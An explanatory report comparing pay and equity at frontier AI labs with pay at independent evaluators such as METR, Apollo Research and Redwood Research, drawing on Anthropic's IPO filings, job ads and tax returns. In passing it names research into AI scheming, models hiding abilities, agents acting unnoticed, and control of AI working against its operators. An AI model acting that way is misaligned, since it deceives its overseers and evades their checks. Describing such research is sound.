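# Pay, equity and staffing at frontier AI labs and at the independent evaluators who assess them

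## Who evaluates frontier AI from outside, and how is pay on each side made up?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each lab tests its own models but has a commercial interest in the results, which is partly why independent evaluators exist. These are outside organizations that test a lab's models or review its safety claims, and they include nonprofits, for-profit assurance firms and government institutes. They compete with the labs for the same people. A large part of lab pay comes as shares, which nonprofits and governments do not have, so what an evaluator can offer depends on its legal form as well as its budget.

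### The evaluators and their work

The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, lists confirmation and robustness among the purposes of outside assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions, and they sometimes rerun the tests. In a robustness assessment, they test the same safety claims with their own methods. Both require people who understand how a lab trains its models. Elizabeth Barnes, who heads the evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that the labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of training and safeguards, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at a lab.

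METR's staff measure what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently, they have studied whether agents might act in ways no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. Donations fund nearly all of this work, and METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It declines donations from employees of frontier AI companies and has taken no money from the companies themselves, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them.

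Apollo Research is an assurance firm, a company that sells testing, auditing or security assessment of AI systems. Its staff test models for scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate) and build software that monitors AI coding agents. Until January 2026 it operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that houses projects with no charitable status of their own. It then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change mainly because demand for its work was growing and it expected to struggle to keep up as a nonprofit.

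The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards. It also builds tools for other evaluators, including an engineering playbook that it presented in Seoul at a July meeting of NAAIMES, the international network of such institutes (UK AISI, 2026). The network has published guidance for third-party evaluators on matters such as capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do (NAAIMES, 2026). The American counterpart to the UK institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. The three kinds of evaluator are not fully separate in practice, since the UK institute helps fund METR.

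Some evaluators now work embedded in the labs, employed by an outside body but with access close to that of the lab's own staff. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that outsiders need this deeper access to find problems that arise earlier in development and are missed when only the finished model is tested. Embedded evaluators may work alongside lab staff on the same systems but have very different pay packages.

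### The parts of a pay package

Salary is the fixed part of pay. A bonus is an additional cash payment, usually yearly, that may depend on the employee's or the company's performance. Equity is ownership in the company. Total compensation is the sum of all three, counting equity at its yearly value, which is the hardest part to determine.

Labs grant equity mainly in two forms. An option is the right to buy a share later at an exercise price fixed on the day of the grant, so the holder gains only the difference between that price and the market price. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a share that the holder doesn't have to pay for. Anthropic's staff hold both. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under option, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and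 about 1.03 billion under RSUs. At the listing price of $83, an average option was worth about $80 and an RSU $83. The gap would be much larger for someone who joined late, with an exercise price close to the market price.

Staff earn the right to keep either form of equity over time, on a schedule called vesting. It often runs four years, with nothing vesting in the first twelve months, and anyone who leaves early forfeits whatever hasn't vested. Private companies often also make RSUs conditional on a sale or public listing of the company, so that staff don't owe tax on shares they can't sell.

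Shares in a private company are also hard to sell because they have no open market, so some companies organise a tender offer, in which staff may sell part of their holding to investors at a set price. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was preparing one. Nine months later the company listed at a value of more than $1 trillion, so anyone who sold in February would have had cash early but missed much of the rise.

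A public listing, or IPO, puts a company's shares on a stock exchange, which gives staff's shares a market price but does not by itself give staff money. Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares in November, of which existing holders were selling only about 2.4%; the company sold the rest to raise funds. Insiders agree not to sell during a lock-up period after the listing, customarily 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic chose a staged release. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that staff other than the founders could sell a tenth of their stock on the first day of trading, and that a further 35% would follow once the company had published its 2026 earnings.

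The share price can move a long way while people wait to sell. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed the next day at $88.30. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) forecasts that lock-up releases will also push the price down, since about 1.6 billion shares from all kinds of holder become saleable by early February 2027 and another 1.7 billion after the annual results. Some holders still cannot sell freely once a lock-up ends. Cooley's *Shares eligible for future sale*, a law firm's model text for prospectuses, also makes sales subject to US securities rules and the company's own insider trading policy.

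### One grant, from offer letter to cash

Suppose a private lab offers a researcher a salary of $300,000, a $30,000 bonus and 40,000 RSUs. The latest funding round priced the shares at $25, so in the offer letter the lab values the grant at $1 million over four years and total compensation at $580,000 a year. A quarter of the units vest after one year and the rest in equal quarterly batches. For simplicity, the lab hands over each share as it vests.

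| Month | Event | Share price | Shares sold | Cash before tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Offer letter: 40,000 units | $25 | 0 | $0 |
| 12 | First 10,000 units vest | $30 | 0 | $0 |
| 18 | 15,000 vested; a tender offer allows sale of one fifth | $40 | 3,000 | $120,000 |
| 36 | 30,000 vested; the lab lists; 10% of the vested shares still held are free of lock-up | $60 | 2,700 | $162,000 |
| 42 | 35,000 vested; lock-up ends; the researcher sells everything and resigns | $45 | 29,300 | $1,318,500 |

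The researcher ends up with about $1.6 million before tax and forfeits 5,000 units. Other figures for the same grant are also correct. The offer letter valued it at $1 million. On the day of the listing, a journalist could have valued the remaining 37,000 units at $2.2 million, although 10,000 of them had not vested. The lab's accounts would show roughly $875,000, because stock-based compensation, the cost a company records for equity given to staff, is normally based on the price on the day of the grant and ignores later price changes.

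If the grant had been 40,000 options with an exercise price of $25, the same sales would have brought in about $725,000, because the holder would first have had to pay $25 for each share. If the share price had fallen to $20, the options would have been worthless, while the RSUs would still have had some value. Option holders also have decisions to make. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide for Anthropic staff, raises the questions of whether to exercise before a listing, what the tax bill might be, and how much of one's wealth should be in a single company.

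### Who has shares to give

METR can raise salaries as far as its donors allow, but it cannot offer staff equity that might multiply in value. A share is a claim on a company's profits and on what a buyer would pay for the company. METR is a charity, so it has no owners, and US law bars it from distributing its surplus to private individuals.

When Apollo Research converted from a nonprofit to a company, the new company could not legally take what the nonprofit had built without paying for it. It hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted and bought it from the nonprofit at that price. It also raised a seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares to investors, led by the venture firm 50Y. A company that sells shares to investors can also grant them to employees, so a startup assurance firm can offer pay in a form closer to that of the labs. However, stock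 in a young company has no ready buyers and may well end up worth nothing.

A government institute has no shares to offer either, and it has less freedom than a charity to set salaries. It pays from public funds, on grades that apply across a department or a whole civil service, and a manager who wants to pay above the band generally needs approval from outside the institute. The head of a government institute therefore usually can't decide to match a rival offer, as METR's board can if METR has the money.

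### Where pay figures come from

Job postings are the easiest evidence to find, and they come from the employer. California requires most employers to publish a salary range but not bonus or equity. A lab's posting therefore often leaves out the largest part of the package, while a charity's covers nearly all of it, so comparing postings makes the pay gap look smaller than it is. Ranges can also be too wide to show where most hires land. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, an advertisement reposted on a job board, gives a range of $286,000 to $503,000.

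Crowdsourced sites such as Levels.fyi, where employees enter their own pay, include equity and break pay down by seniority, which hardly any other source does. But contributors are self-selected, and people with unusually good offers may be more likely to report them. Contributors also enter equity at whatever valuation they have in mind. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff is unlikely to attract enough entries for a useful average. Researchers still use these figures because they lack better ones. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) compares pay ranging from around $50,000 a year for postdocs to over $30 million for star researchers. It took the postdoc figure from US science agency data, the professors' from a survey, the ordinary lab researchers' from Levels.fyi and the stars' from news reports. Epoch calls the results ballpark estimates, which seems right because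 the sources do not all count the same things as pay.

Securities filings cover every employee and carry legal penalties for misstatement, but they yield averages at accounting value. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, used Anthropic's prospectus to calculate an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month. That average includes sales and office staff as well as researchers. It also appears to divide the whole quarter's cost by the headcount at the end of the quarter, about 5,300, which understates the cost per person if the company was hiring quickly.

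Fore used the same prospectus to report a much larger figure, saying the average employee would be worth about $43.9 million. That is the number of outstanding options and RSUs multiplied by $83 and divided by 5,300 employees. It is not a year's pay, and it is a poor guide to wealth. EconoTimes points out that the RSUs, about 37% of the total, had not yet vested, and that the calculation ignores some $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise their options. It also leaves out any shares that staff already owned outright.

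Averages also mislead because early employees hold so much. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 of them more than $100 million. If those counts are roughly right and refer to current staff, the median employee held about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. That figure comes from a model of who holds what, because the prospectus gives only totals.

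Charities in the United States file a yearly public tax return, Form 990. It lists pay for named individuals, which makes it the most reliable evidence available of what a nonprofit actually paid someone. With extensions, a return can arrive almost a year after the financial year it covers, and pay in this field can change a lot in that time. The form requires individual figures only for directors, officers, key employees and the five best-paid other employees above a threshold, so a junior researcher's salary won't appear. A project under a fiscal sponsor doesn't file its own return.

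Press reports of single offers appear quickly and are sometimes the only evidence of what a lab will pay for a particular person. They almost always describe extreme cases, because ordinary offers are not news. According to Epoch AI, a small edge in judgement can justify a huge difference in pay, because a lab can run only so many large experiments and choosing them slightly better improves a product with hundreds of millions of users. The great majority of lab staff are not in that market. The reported figure may also cover several years and depend on staying for all of them. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after one year. On an even four-year vesting schedule, a year's service would earn a quarter of the shares.

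## How much do frontier labs pay, and how much of it is equity?

Anthropic's pay is easier to study than any other frontier lab's because a company has to publish its accounts before it lists shares in the United States. In the third quarter of 2026, the average employee cost Anthropic between $1.3 million and $1.4 million at an annual rate, and equity made up a little under two thirds of that. Mid-level researchers at OpenAI seem to earn about $1 million a year. A few stars across the industry earn tens of millions.

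### What the average Anthropic employee costs

Anthropic spent about $1.7 billion on staff between July and September 2026. The total includes equity, salaries, bonuses, benefits and the company's share of payroll taxes, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Business Insider. Stock-based compensation was $1.07 billion, according to *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (EconoTimes, 2026). That leaves about $630 million for salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

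Calculating a figure per person requires the average headcount over the quarter, which has to be estimated. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Average headcount in the third quarter was about 5,000 if Anthropic added the same number of people every month between those dates, or about 4,700 if it grew by the same percentage every month. The table uses the midpoint, 4,850, and shows the end-of-quarter headcount for comparison.

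| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | Cost in the quarter | Yearly rate per employee (4,850 staff) | Yearly rate per employee (5,300 staff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-based compensation | $1.07 billion | $882,000 | $808,000 |
| Salaries, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes | $0.63 billion | $520,000 | $475,000 |
| Total | $1.70 billion | $1.40 million | $1.28 million |

For the first row, $1.07 billion divided by 4,850 is about $221,000 for the quarter, or $882,000 annualized. The second row is the closest figure here to an average salary, but it includes insurance and taxes that employees don't receive as cash. Average cash pay is probably somewhat above $400,000.

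These are averages, and a few very large packages can raise an average well above what most people get. If 99 people earn $1 million each and one earns $30 million, the average is $1.29 million but the median is $1 million. Anthropic's average also includes recruiters and lawyers, whose pay probably lowers it. The median researcher could therefore earn more or less than $1.4 million.

The $882,000 figure is an accounting cost fixed at the date of grant, not an amount anyone took home in shares that year. The company had not yet listed in the third quarter, so staff could not sell their shares on an exchange. Some will also leave before their shares vest.

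The accounting cost also seems to leave out much of what Anthropic had already promised. EconoTimes reports that on 30 September the company had $32.3 billion of compensation cost for RSUs that it had not yet recorded. Spread evenly over four years, that would be about $2 billion a quarter, nearly twice the stock-based compensation that Anthropic recorded for options and RSUs together. Anthropic may have granted many of the units late in the period. Or the units may vest only if the company lists, in which case US accounting rules generally keep their cost out of the accounts until the listing happens. The second explanation would fit with none of the units having vested by November. If it is right, the accounts for the last quarter of 2026 will show a very large one-off charge, and dividing that charge by headcount will give a startlingly high figure for average pay.

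On the same four-year schedule, the unrecorded cost is about $1.5 million per employee per year. One can't simply add this to the $882,000, since some of the recorded cost may come from the same units. But the figure suggests that by late 2026 Anthropic was promising equity considerably faster than the table implies.

There were about 1.03 billion units, so the unrecorded cost is roughly $31 a unit, compared with a listing price of $83. The units come to about $6 million per employee at the unrecorded cost and $16 million at the listing price.

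Most of the growth in Anthropic's staff costs has come from equity too. Personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 were $3.152 billion, nearly six times those of a year earlier. EconoTimes reports that stock-based compensation rose by $1.9 billion and cash pay by $510 million, and that Anthropic attributed both to hiring. Third-quarter expenses were only about 8% above the average for the previous two quarters, although headcount had almost certainly grown faster. The February tender offer might partly explain this. When staff sell shares for more than their accounting value, the company often has to record the difference as compensation, which would have inflated the first-half figure.

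### Pay at the top of Anthropic

Equity makes up an even larger share of the chief executive's pay. Dario Amodei earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*). Anthropic recently doubled his salary to $1.4 million (The News International, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pulled in $18 Million last Year*). If his old salary of about $700,000 applied throughout 2025, it made up around 4% of his pay that year.

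Amodei's 2025 pay as chief executive, $18 million, is tiny next to the stake he already owned. Fore cites an estimate of about $19.9 billion for each of the seven co-founders' stakes at the listing price, roughly a thousand times that pay. Early employees' annual pay is also a poor measure of how much they stand to gain or lose with the company, though the amounts are smaller.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

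Epoch AI estimates that most researchers at frontier labs earn about $1 million a year in total compensation, based on self-reported Levels.fyi entries for OpenAI researchers at levels L4 and L5, roughly the middle of the ladder. Anthropic's average, which comes from a securities filing, is similar, and this gives the estimate some support because the two sources are so different.

OpenAI seems to rely on equity at least as much. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was offering more stock-based compensation than its competitors by the end of 2025.

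Google DeepMind's staff, by contrast, receive shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, which has been publicly traded since 2004, so they can generally sell each batch as it vests. This makes the shares worth more to a cautious employee than private stock with the same nominal value, but someone joining in 2026 can't expect Alphabet's share price to multiply the way a young company's might.

Pay has risen since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's staffing costs were then around $345,000 per employee, according to a New York Times estimate repeated in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The same article puts top pay at $500,000 by 2017 and says packages for the most senior software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023. Anthropic's average cost per employee, across all jobs, is now about twice what a top engineer could get three years ago.

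### How a small grant became worth millions

Someone with 100,000 Anthropic options at the average exercise price of $2.91 would have gained nothing by exercising them on the day of the grant, when the underlying shares were worth $291,000. After subtracting the exercise price, the options were worth $8 million at the listing price of $83, $10.9 million when trading opened at $111.50, and $9.4 million at the first day's close of $97.17.

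On these terms, 12,500 options were enough to make someone a millionaire, though the underlying shares were worth about $36,000 when the options were granted.

The price is low partly because a private company sets it from a valuation of its ordinary shares. That valuation is usually lower than what investors pay in the same year, because investors buy shares that entitle them to be repaid first if the company does badly. An employee who joins just after a funding round can therefore receive options priced well below what investors paid per share.

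People who joined later gained much less on each dollar of equity. Between the February tender offer and the listing, Anthropic's value rose from $350 billion to between $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion, depending on whether one counts shares it has promised but not yet issued. RSUs that Anthropic valued at $1 million in February were therefore worth perhaps $3 million or $4 million at the listing, and less if the company had issued many new shares in between. That is a large return for nine months, but much smaller than the more than 28-fold rise on the average option.

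Fortunes above $100 million probably belong to a small group from the early years; Fore cites a count of at least 400 early hires. But Cameron reports estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 Anthropic employees have more than $10 million, and the company had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024. If the estimate is roughly correct and refers to current staff, around 1,900 or more of those people joined in 2025 or 2026. A researcher who chose an evaluation nonprofit over Anthropic in early 2025, too late to be an early employee, may well have given up $10 million.

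### What staff could sell, and when

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, shows existing stockholders selling 23.6 million shares in the listing. At the final price, those shares were worth just under $2 billion. The sellers were not necessarily employees.

The staged release from the lock-up mattered more. If all 100,000 of the person's options had vested and counted towards the 10% allowance, they could sell 10,000 shares on the first day. That would have raised between $940,000 and $1.1 million before tax at the opening and closing prices, out of a paper gain of around $10 million. A tenth of all staff's outstanding options comes to about $14 billion at the listing price, again assuming all had vested.

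Anthropic also gave employees other than the founders a class of stock, called Class E, that lets them vote on a few limited matters. They cannot sell it and it has no economic rights, so it adds nothing to their pay.

Sums like these affect who applies. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore) reports that the company has been asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, and that Amodei has reportedly worried about AI workers putting money ahead of mission. The question may filter out a few people, but any candidate who has read about the company knows which answer it wants. The later hires who had the most to gain from the listing also had the best chance to learn of the question beforehand.

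### The Meta offers of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to build a leading AI group quickly by hiring researchers from other labs. It had already recruited Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to run the group, called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then drew up a list of candidates and visited some of them at home.

The pay was unusual in form as well as size. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes packages worth up to $300 million over four years. The money recruits could use soon sometimes far exceeded the slowly vesting options offered elsewhere. Meta also compensated people for equity they would forfeit by leaving their employers. Unvested shares are the main thing that keeps researchers from leaving, so a rival that pays for them in full removes a strong incentive to stay.

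The size and number of Meta's offers were disputed from the start. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta was offering packages of $100 million or more to key OpenAI staff. Altman knew what employees had told their managers, but he also had an interest in how the story came across. Konrad (2025), in *What OpenAI Researcher Salaries Tell Us About The AI Talent Battle*, notes that Wired then reported offers far above $100 million to a few people, and that Meta disputed the claim. Almost a year later, Epoch AI still described the $100 million packages as alleged.

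Some of the confusion is about what period a figure covers. A package of $300 million over four years is $75 million a year, and a reported "$100 million" could be pay for one year, pay for the whole term or a signing bonus. Konrad put pay for top researchers who change teams at more than $10 million a year, which is still extraordinary but much lower than the headline figures.

The evidence on individual cases is a bit firmer, though most of the figures come from unnamed sources. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, both went to Meta. Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, left for a package that Bloomberg put at hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. That was more than Apple paid any of its leaders except the chief executive, and Apple declined to match it. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, turned down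 a package that the Wall Street Journal said included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, but joined Meta a few months later.

Other companies responded by hiring from rivals. Microsoft hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google. Elon Musk called Meta's offers "insane" and hired over a dozen Meta employees for xAI, arguing that its shares had more room to grow. According to Konrad, the investor Sarah Guo said that some researchers had begun paying agents to negotiate for them, as athletes do.

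OpenAI's response probably reached the largest number of ordinary staff. It gave retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, more than a typical researcher's total yearly pay, and let new hires' options vest faster. Faster vesting is an odder way to retain staff, because people whose options have vested have less to lose by leaving. It makes more sense as a way to attract new hires, who no longer have to stay a year at a company they might dislike before their options start to vest. It also partly counters buyouts like those Meta was offering, because a recruit with few unvested shares has little for a rival to replace.

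Meta's largest reported offers went to a handful of people, and Anthropic's high average comes mainly from its share price, so I would not infer from the campaign that pay rose by as much in general. The campaign did show that a lab could lose a key researcher within days to a competitor willing to ignore normal pay structures. Such offers did not always keep people for long, and the billion-dollar recruit left after a year.

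### Why a few researchers earn ten times more than their colleagues

Epoch AI explains the highest pay in the market with what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Small differences in ability can produce very large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a big market and several less able people can't replace someone more able. Singers meet both conditions, but plumbers meet neither, since fixing one sink takes time away from the next and two decent plumbers can do the work of one excellent plumber.

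Epoch supports the first condition with US labour statistics. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4. This is suggestive, but actors differ from truck drivers in many other ways, including how often they are out of work.

For the second condition, Epoch imagines a lab with enough computing power for ten large experiments. A very good researcher gets useful insights from two of them and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help, because they would all find the same two insights. If each insight is worth $50 million to the lab, the superstar is worth $50 million more than the very good researcher.

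This example shows only the most the lab would pay. If there were just one lab, it could keep nearly all of the $50 million, because the superstar would have nowhere else to go. Pay approaches the maximum when a second lab wants the same person, as Meta did in the summer of 2025. Some researchers' offers rose far more than tenfold that summer without a matching rise in their ability, which is decent evidence for Epoch's claim that pay gaps overstate gaps in ability.

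Epoch mentions several causes besides the superstar effect. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. Many also manage teams. Labs that believe they are in a race may value a small advantage very highly, possibly more than it is worth to society. They may also be wrong about how much individual researchers matter. Epoch knows of no good way to measure researcher quality, so no direct test can separate these explanations from the superstar effect.

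*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* makes a simpler argument, that a company spending tens of billions on data centers can afford to spend a small percentage of that on salaries. Anthropic's accounts suggest the percentage is not so small. In the first half of 2026, its personnel expenses equaled about 35% of the $8.945 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure. Most of those personnel expenses were equity, though, which did not reduce the cash available for chips.

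### Does the same explanation apply to evaluation staff?

Evaluators can have enormous reach. Epoch puts ChatGPT's users at almost a billion, and the same few models serve all of them, so one person who finds a dangerous flaw before a release protects them all. But the superstar effect raises pay only when reach brings in revenue. A researcher who improves a model brings the lab more revenue, which the lab can share. An outside evaluator who finds a flaw may delay a product, and the users and bystanders who benefit pay the evaluator nothing. The evaluator's work could be as valuable to society as the star researcher's without adding anything to the evaluator's salary.

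Whether several evaluators can replace one excellent evaluator depends on the task. Writing test questions, running standard benchmarks and reading records of an agent's actions all go faster with more people. Deciding which danger to look for, or judging whether a model is hiding an ability, looks more like Epoch's experiments, because ten people who share a blind spot will all miss the same thing. Access to an unreleased model is also often short, so a team may not get a second try.

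However, outside evaluators can avoid the overlap in Epoch's example, where a second very good researcher only finds the same insights as the first. They can use different methods or come from different fields, an option a lab's research team mostly lacks, and that is much of the reason for having more than one evaluator. Adding a second evaluator who is slightly worse but thinks differently may uncover more than relying on one star. The case for paying evaluators like superstars is therefore weak for most roles but plausible for a few senior ones.

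The other causes of high lab pay apply unevenly to evaluators. Heads of evaluation teams manage people, as senior lab researchers do, and could claim the same premium. Knowledge of a lab's unpublished methods would be valuable to its competitors, but an evaluator who sold it would lose future contracts. The race between labs raises evaluators' pay only indirectly, when labs try to hire them.

For most evaluators, the alternative is an ordinary job at a lab, not a position like that of Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher Epoch uses as its example of a star. The superstar effect explains rather little about pay in these ordinary jobs. An employee with 100,000 options at $2.91 gained $8 million by the listing, whether that person designed new training methods or tested models for safety. A brilliant colleague who arrived two years later with the same number of shares at a higher price gained less.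 A lab can therefore outbid a nonprofit for a competent evaluator with its standard offer, even if it does not think the person is exceptional.

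## What do evaluation nonprofits and assurance firms pay, and what does a researcher give up?

METR advertised technical jobs in 2026 at salaries from about $286,000 to $579,000, roughly what labs pay in cash for similar work. A researcher who chooses METR over a lab gives up the lab's shares, which can be worth more than the salary. Several other evaluators pay less than METR, including Apollo Research, although Apollo can offer shares.

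### METR

METR's base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs", as its *Careers* page claims. METR (2026) advertised for general technical staff at $285,548 to $503,116 a year, while OpenAI offers $295,000 to $500,000 to researchers in San Francisco who work on alignment (getting models to behave as intended). OpenAI also offers equity and, for some staff, a bonus. METR's advert doesn't include equity, but it does state that METR might pay "much higher" than the listed range for very experienced and exceptional researchers.

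Security specialists earn more. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* lists a range of $402,048 to $578,583 for people who will spend up to several weeks at a time inside a lab, investigating incidents such as cyberattacks carried out by AI agents. Ottenheimer (2026) quotes the same range in *METR DFIR Role*, a blog post of 2 September, and clearly considers it extravagant. Another posting, METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, lists $328,000 to $579,000 for someone with at least seven years' experience to protect the systems on which METR runs unreleased models. The range for an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience is lower, at $285,548 to $428,581. METR probably has to pay more for security skills because so many employers outside AI want them too.

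These ranges have risen quickly. In 2024 METR advertised for research engineers at $180,000 to $420,000, and by late 2025 its range for researchers was $257,795 to $450,885. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, from March 2026, listed $250,000 to $450,000, and METR then raised both ends by more than 10%. Since 2024 the bottom of the range has risen 59% and the top 20%, although the jobs are not quite the same. METR may be paying its junior staff much better, or it may have stopped hiring such junior people.

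Nobody listed on METR's tax return for 2024 earned as much as the lowest salary in its 2026 range for technical staff. The return, published in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows that the highest-paid person received about $268,000 from METR and a related organization combined. Elizabeth Barnes, who heads METR, received about $248,000 on the same basis. ProPublica has no earlier return for METR, and some of the people listed may have worked for only part of the year, so their full-year salaries could have been higher.

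METR's benefits have improved as well. A notice from January 2023 listed only health insurance, disability cover, a mental health allowance and unlimited time off. METR now gives new parents 21 weeks of leave, pays for fertility treatment and relocation, and matches retirement contributions in full up to 8% of salary. Federal law limits most employees' contributions to $24,500 in 2026, so METR would match only about that much for someone on $500,000, rather than the full 8% ($40,000). OpenAI also matches retirement contributions and gives parents 20 to 24 weeks of leave, so the benefits do little to change the comparison.

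A charity like METR has one advantage for foreign researchers. Companies have to enter a yearly lottery to sponsor new H-1B visas, the main US work visa for skilled staff, but METR says it can probably sponsor its researchers without entering it. A researcher who loses the lottery may be unable to take a lab job in California at any salary. The exemption belongs to the employer, so someone who later wants to move from METR to a lab generally has to enter the lottery then.

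### Other nonprofits and Apollo Research

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that builds tools for studying how AI models behave, pays about as much as METR. It advertised $310,000 to $500,000 for an engineer to run behavioral evaluations for governments and labs, and $250,000 to $500,000 for a *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*. Staff who do not do research earn much less. In September 2026, Transluce offered $150,000 to $200,000 for a *People Operations Manager*.

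FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI and for the EU's AI Office, pays far less. Its job advert, *Research Lead*, offers $170,000 to $270,000 for setting a research agenda and building a team to carry it out. The top of that range is below the bottom of METR's, partly because FAR.AI hires in Singapore and remotely in most countries, though it may pay exceptional people more. FAR.AI also tells applicants in the advert that a for-profit lab may suit them better if they need equity in a fast-growing startup or the largest computing clusters.

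Redwood Research is a charity that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their operators. It is the best-documented case because ProPublica has four years of its tax returns. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* shows that in 2024 the chief scientist earned $314,922 and the chief executive $272,164, both within a few dollars of the year before. In 2022 the highest-paid employee, a member of technical staff, earned $384,872. Top pay at Redwood was therefore flat or falling while lab pay was climbing. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist on the 2024 return, now appears on METR's list of technical staff.

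Apollo Research is now a company, and its salary range is lower than METR's or Transluce's. Its 2026 posting for a *Research Scientist (Control)* offers $204,000 to $385,000 in San Francisco and £136,000 to £258,000 in London, plus equity. At $1.35 to the pound, the London salaries are about 10% lower than the San Francisco ones.

| Employer | Legal form | Role | Yearly cash pay | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
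| METR | Charity | Technical staff, 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 | None |
| METR | Charity | Forensics, 2026 | $402,000–$579,000 | None |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Behavioral evaluations, 2026 | $310,000–$500,000 | None |
| FAR.AI | Charity | Research lead | $170,000–$270,000 | None |
| Redwood Research | Charity | Chief scientist, paid in 2024 | $315,000 | None |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Control researcher, San Francisco, 2026 | $204,000–$385,000 | Yes |
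| OpenAI, for comparison | Frontier lab | Alignment researcher | $295,000–$500,000 | Yes |

Most of these figures are advertised ranges, and METR's tax return gives reason to doubt that many people earn the maximum. The Redwood figure is actual pay, but it is two years old.

### Does US charity law stop nonprofits from matching the labs?

US law allows charities to pay market rates, but paying an insider more than a reasonable amount counts as a forbidden distribution of the charity's money. Treasury regulations define reasonable pay as what similar enterprises, including taxable companies, would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. An evaluation nonprofit may therefore consider lab salaries when setting its own.

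The main penalties for excessive pay apply to people with substantial influence over the charity. That always includes directors and the chief executive, and it can include a senior researcher who runs a large part of the work. Anyone in that group who is overpaid must return the excess and owes a tax of 25% of it, which rises to 200% if they don't correct the overpayment in time. Managers who knowingly approved the overpayment can also owe tax. An ordinary engineer is unlikely to face these penalties, but a charity that wildly overpaid its engineers could still risk its tax exemption.

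A board can protect itself by having members with no personal interest in the decision approve the pay in advance, gather evidence of what comparable jobs pay, and record their reasons at the time. The tax authority must then presume that the pay is reasonable unless it can show that the evidence was poor. Acceptable evidence includes independent salary surveys and written offers from similar institutions competing for the same person.

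Suppose an evaluation nonprofit wants to keep its head of research, who has a lab offer of $350,000 in salary and $400,000 a year in shares. The board could easily justify paying $500,000 in cash, since labs' advertised base salaries already reach that. Matching the full $750,000 would be harder, but I think a careful board could defend it for the right person. The tax authority might object that a company worth a trillion dollars is not similar to a charity with a few dozen staff, and that $400,000 in cash is worth more than $400,000 in shares that could lose value or be forfeited. The board could answer both objections by discounting the shares and offering, say, $650,000.

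The rule becomes a serious obstacle when a lab's shares rise sharply. If the shares triple, the same lab job ends up paying $1.55 million a year. But the lab never promised that amount, so a board would struggle to cite it as the market rate.

Charities owe a separate federal tax of 21% on whatever they pay an employee above $1 million in a year. Through 2025 the tax applied mainly to a charity's five best-paid employees, and since 2026 it has covered all employees. If a charity matched Anthropic's average cost per employee, about $1.4 million a year, it would owe an extra $84,000 per person, but the $1.4 million itself would be the larger problem.

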